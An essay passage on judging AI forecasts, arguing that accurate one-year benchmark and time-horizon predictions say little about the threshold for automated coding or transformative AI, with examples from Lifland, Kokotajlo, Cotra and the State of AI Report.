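An accurate forecast for one year is evidence about the pace of progress. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows only 3.3-fold. An observed eightfold rise therefore makes the slower rate hard to defend for that year, but it isn't evidence of how long a time horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's engineers.

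Suppose two forecasters start from a time horizon of 40 hours. The first expects a doubling every four months and, like Lifland in the AI Futures Model, thinks an Automated Coder needs a horizon of about 125 working years. That takes 12.6 doublings, or a little over four years. The second expects a doubling every seven months but thinks one working year is enough, as Kokotajlo did by April 2026. That takes 5.6 doublings, or about three years and four months. If the horizon grows eightfold next year, the first forecaster will have predicted its growth correctly, but the second may still be closer to the right date for an Automated Coder.

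Many successful benchmark forecasts also do not amount to many independent tests, because the same models take all the benchmarks and one change in training can raise most of the scores at once. Someone who assumed in early 2025 that reinforcement learning would keep working would have forecast mathematics, programming and time horizons well. Those three successes are closer to one correct prediction, and they are weak evidence about whether the next method will work as well.

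The underestimates justify expecting transformative AI sooner if a forecaster's threshold for it stays the same. But AI reached FrontierMath scores that Todd had expected in 2030 while most of the economy carried on as before. Anyone who had taken such scores as a sign that transformative AI was close should also consider whether it requires more than they had thought. A higher threshold would push the date back, and a record of benchmark scores isn't enough to determine whether that delay would outweigh the faster progress.

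Cotra's reaction to her mistake illustrates the difference. In January she had given a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters had told her this seemed high, but in March she again thought it was about right. Her estimate was no higher than in January, although the time horizon she expected had risen more than fourfold. She still doubted that AI had the judgement and creativity that research needs, and METR's tasks measure little of either.

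Forecasts are rarely tested over longer periods. In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* presents his own evaluation of it five years later. Predicting five years ahead is much harder than predicting one, especially in a detailed story. But the essay ends in 2026, so even a perfect score would not test his dates for superhuman AI.

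Some forecasts of general AI can't be scored. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* publishes predictions for the coming year and grades them the year after. Of last year's ten, two were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. The last of its nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". As Lee points out, the prediction doesn't define AGI, so readers in late 2027 could look at the same AI systems and disagree about whether it came true.
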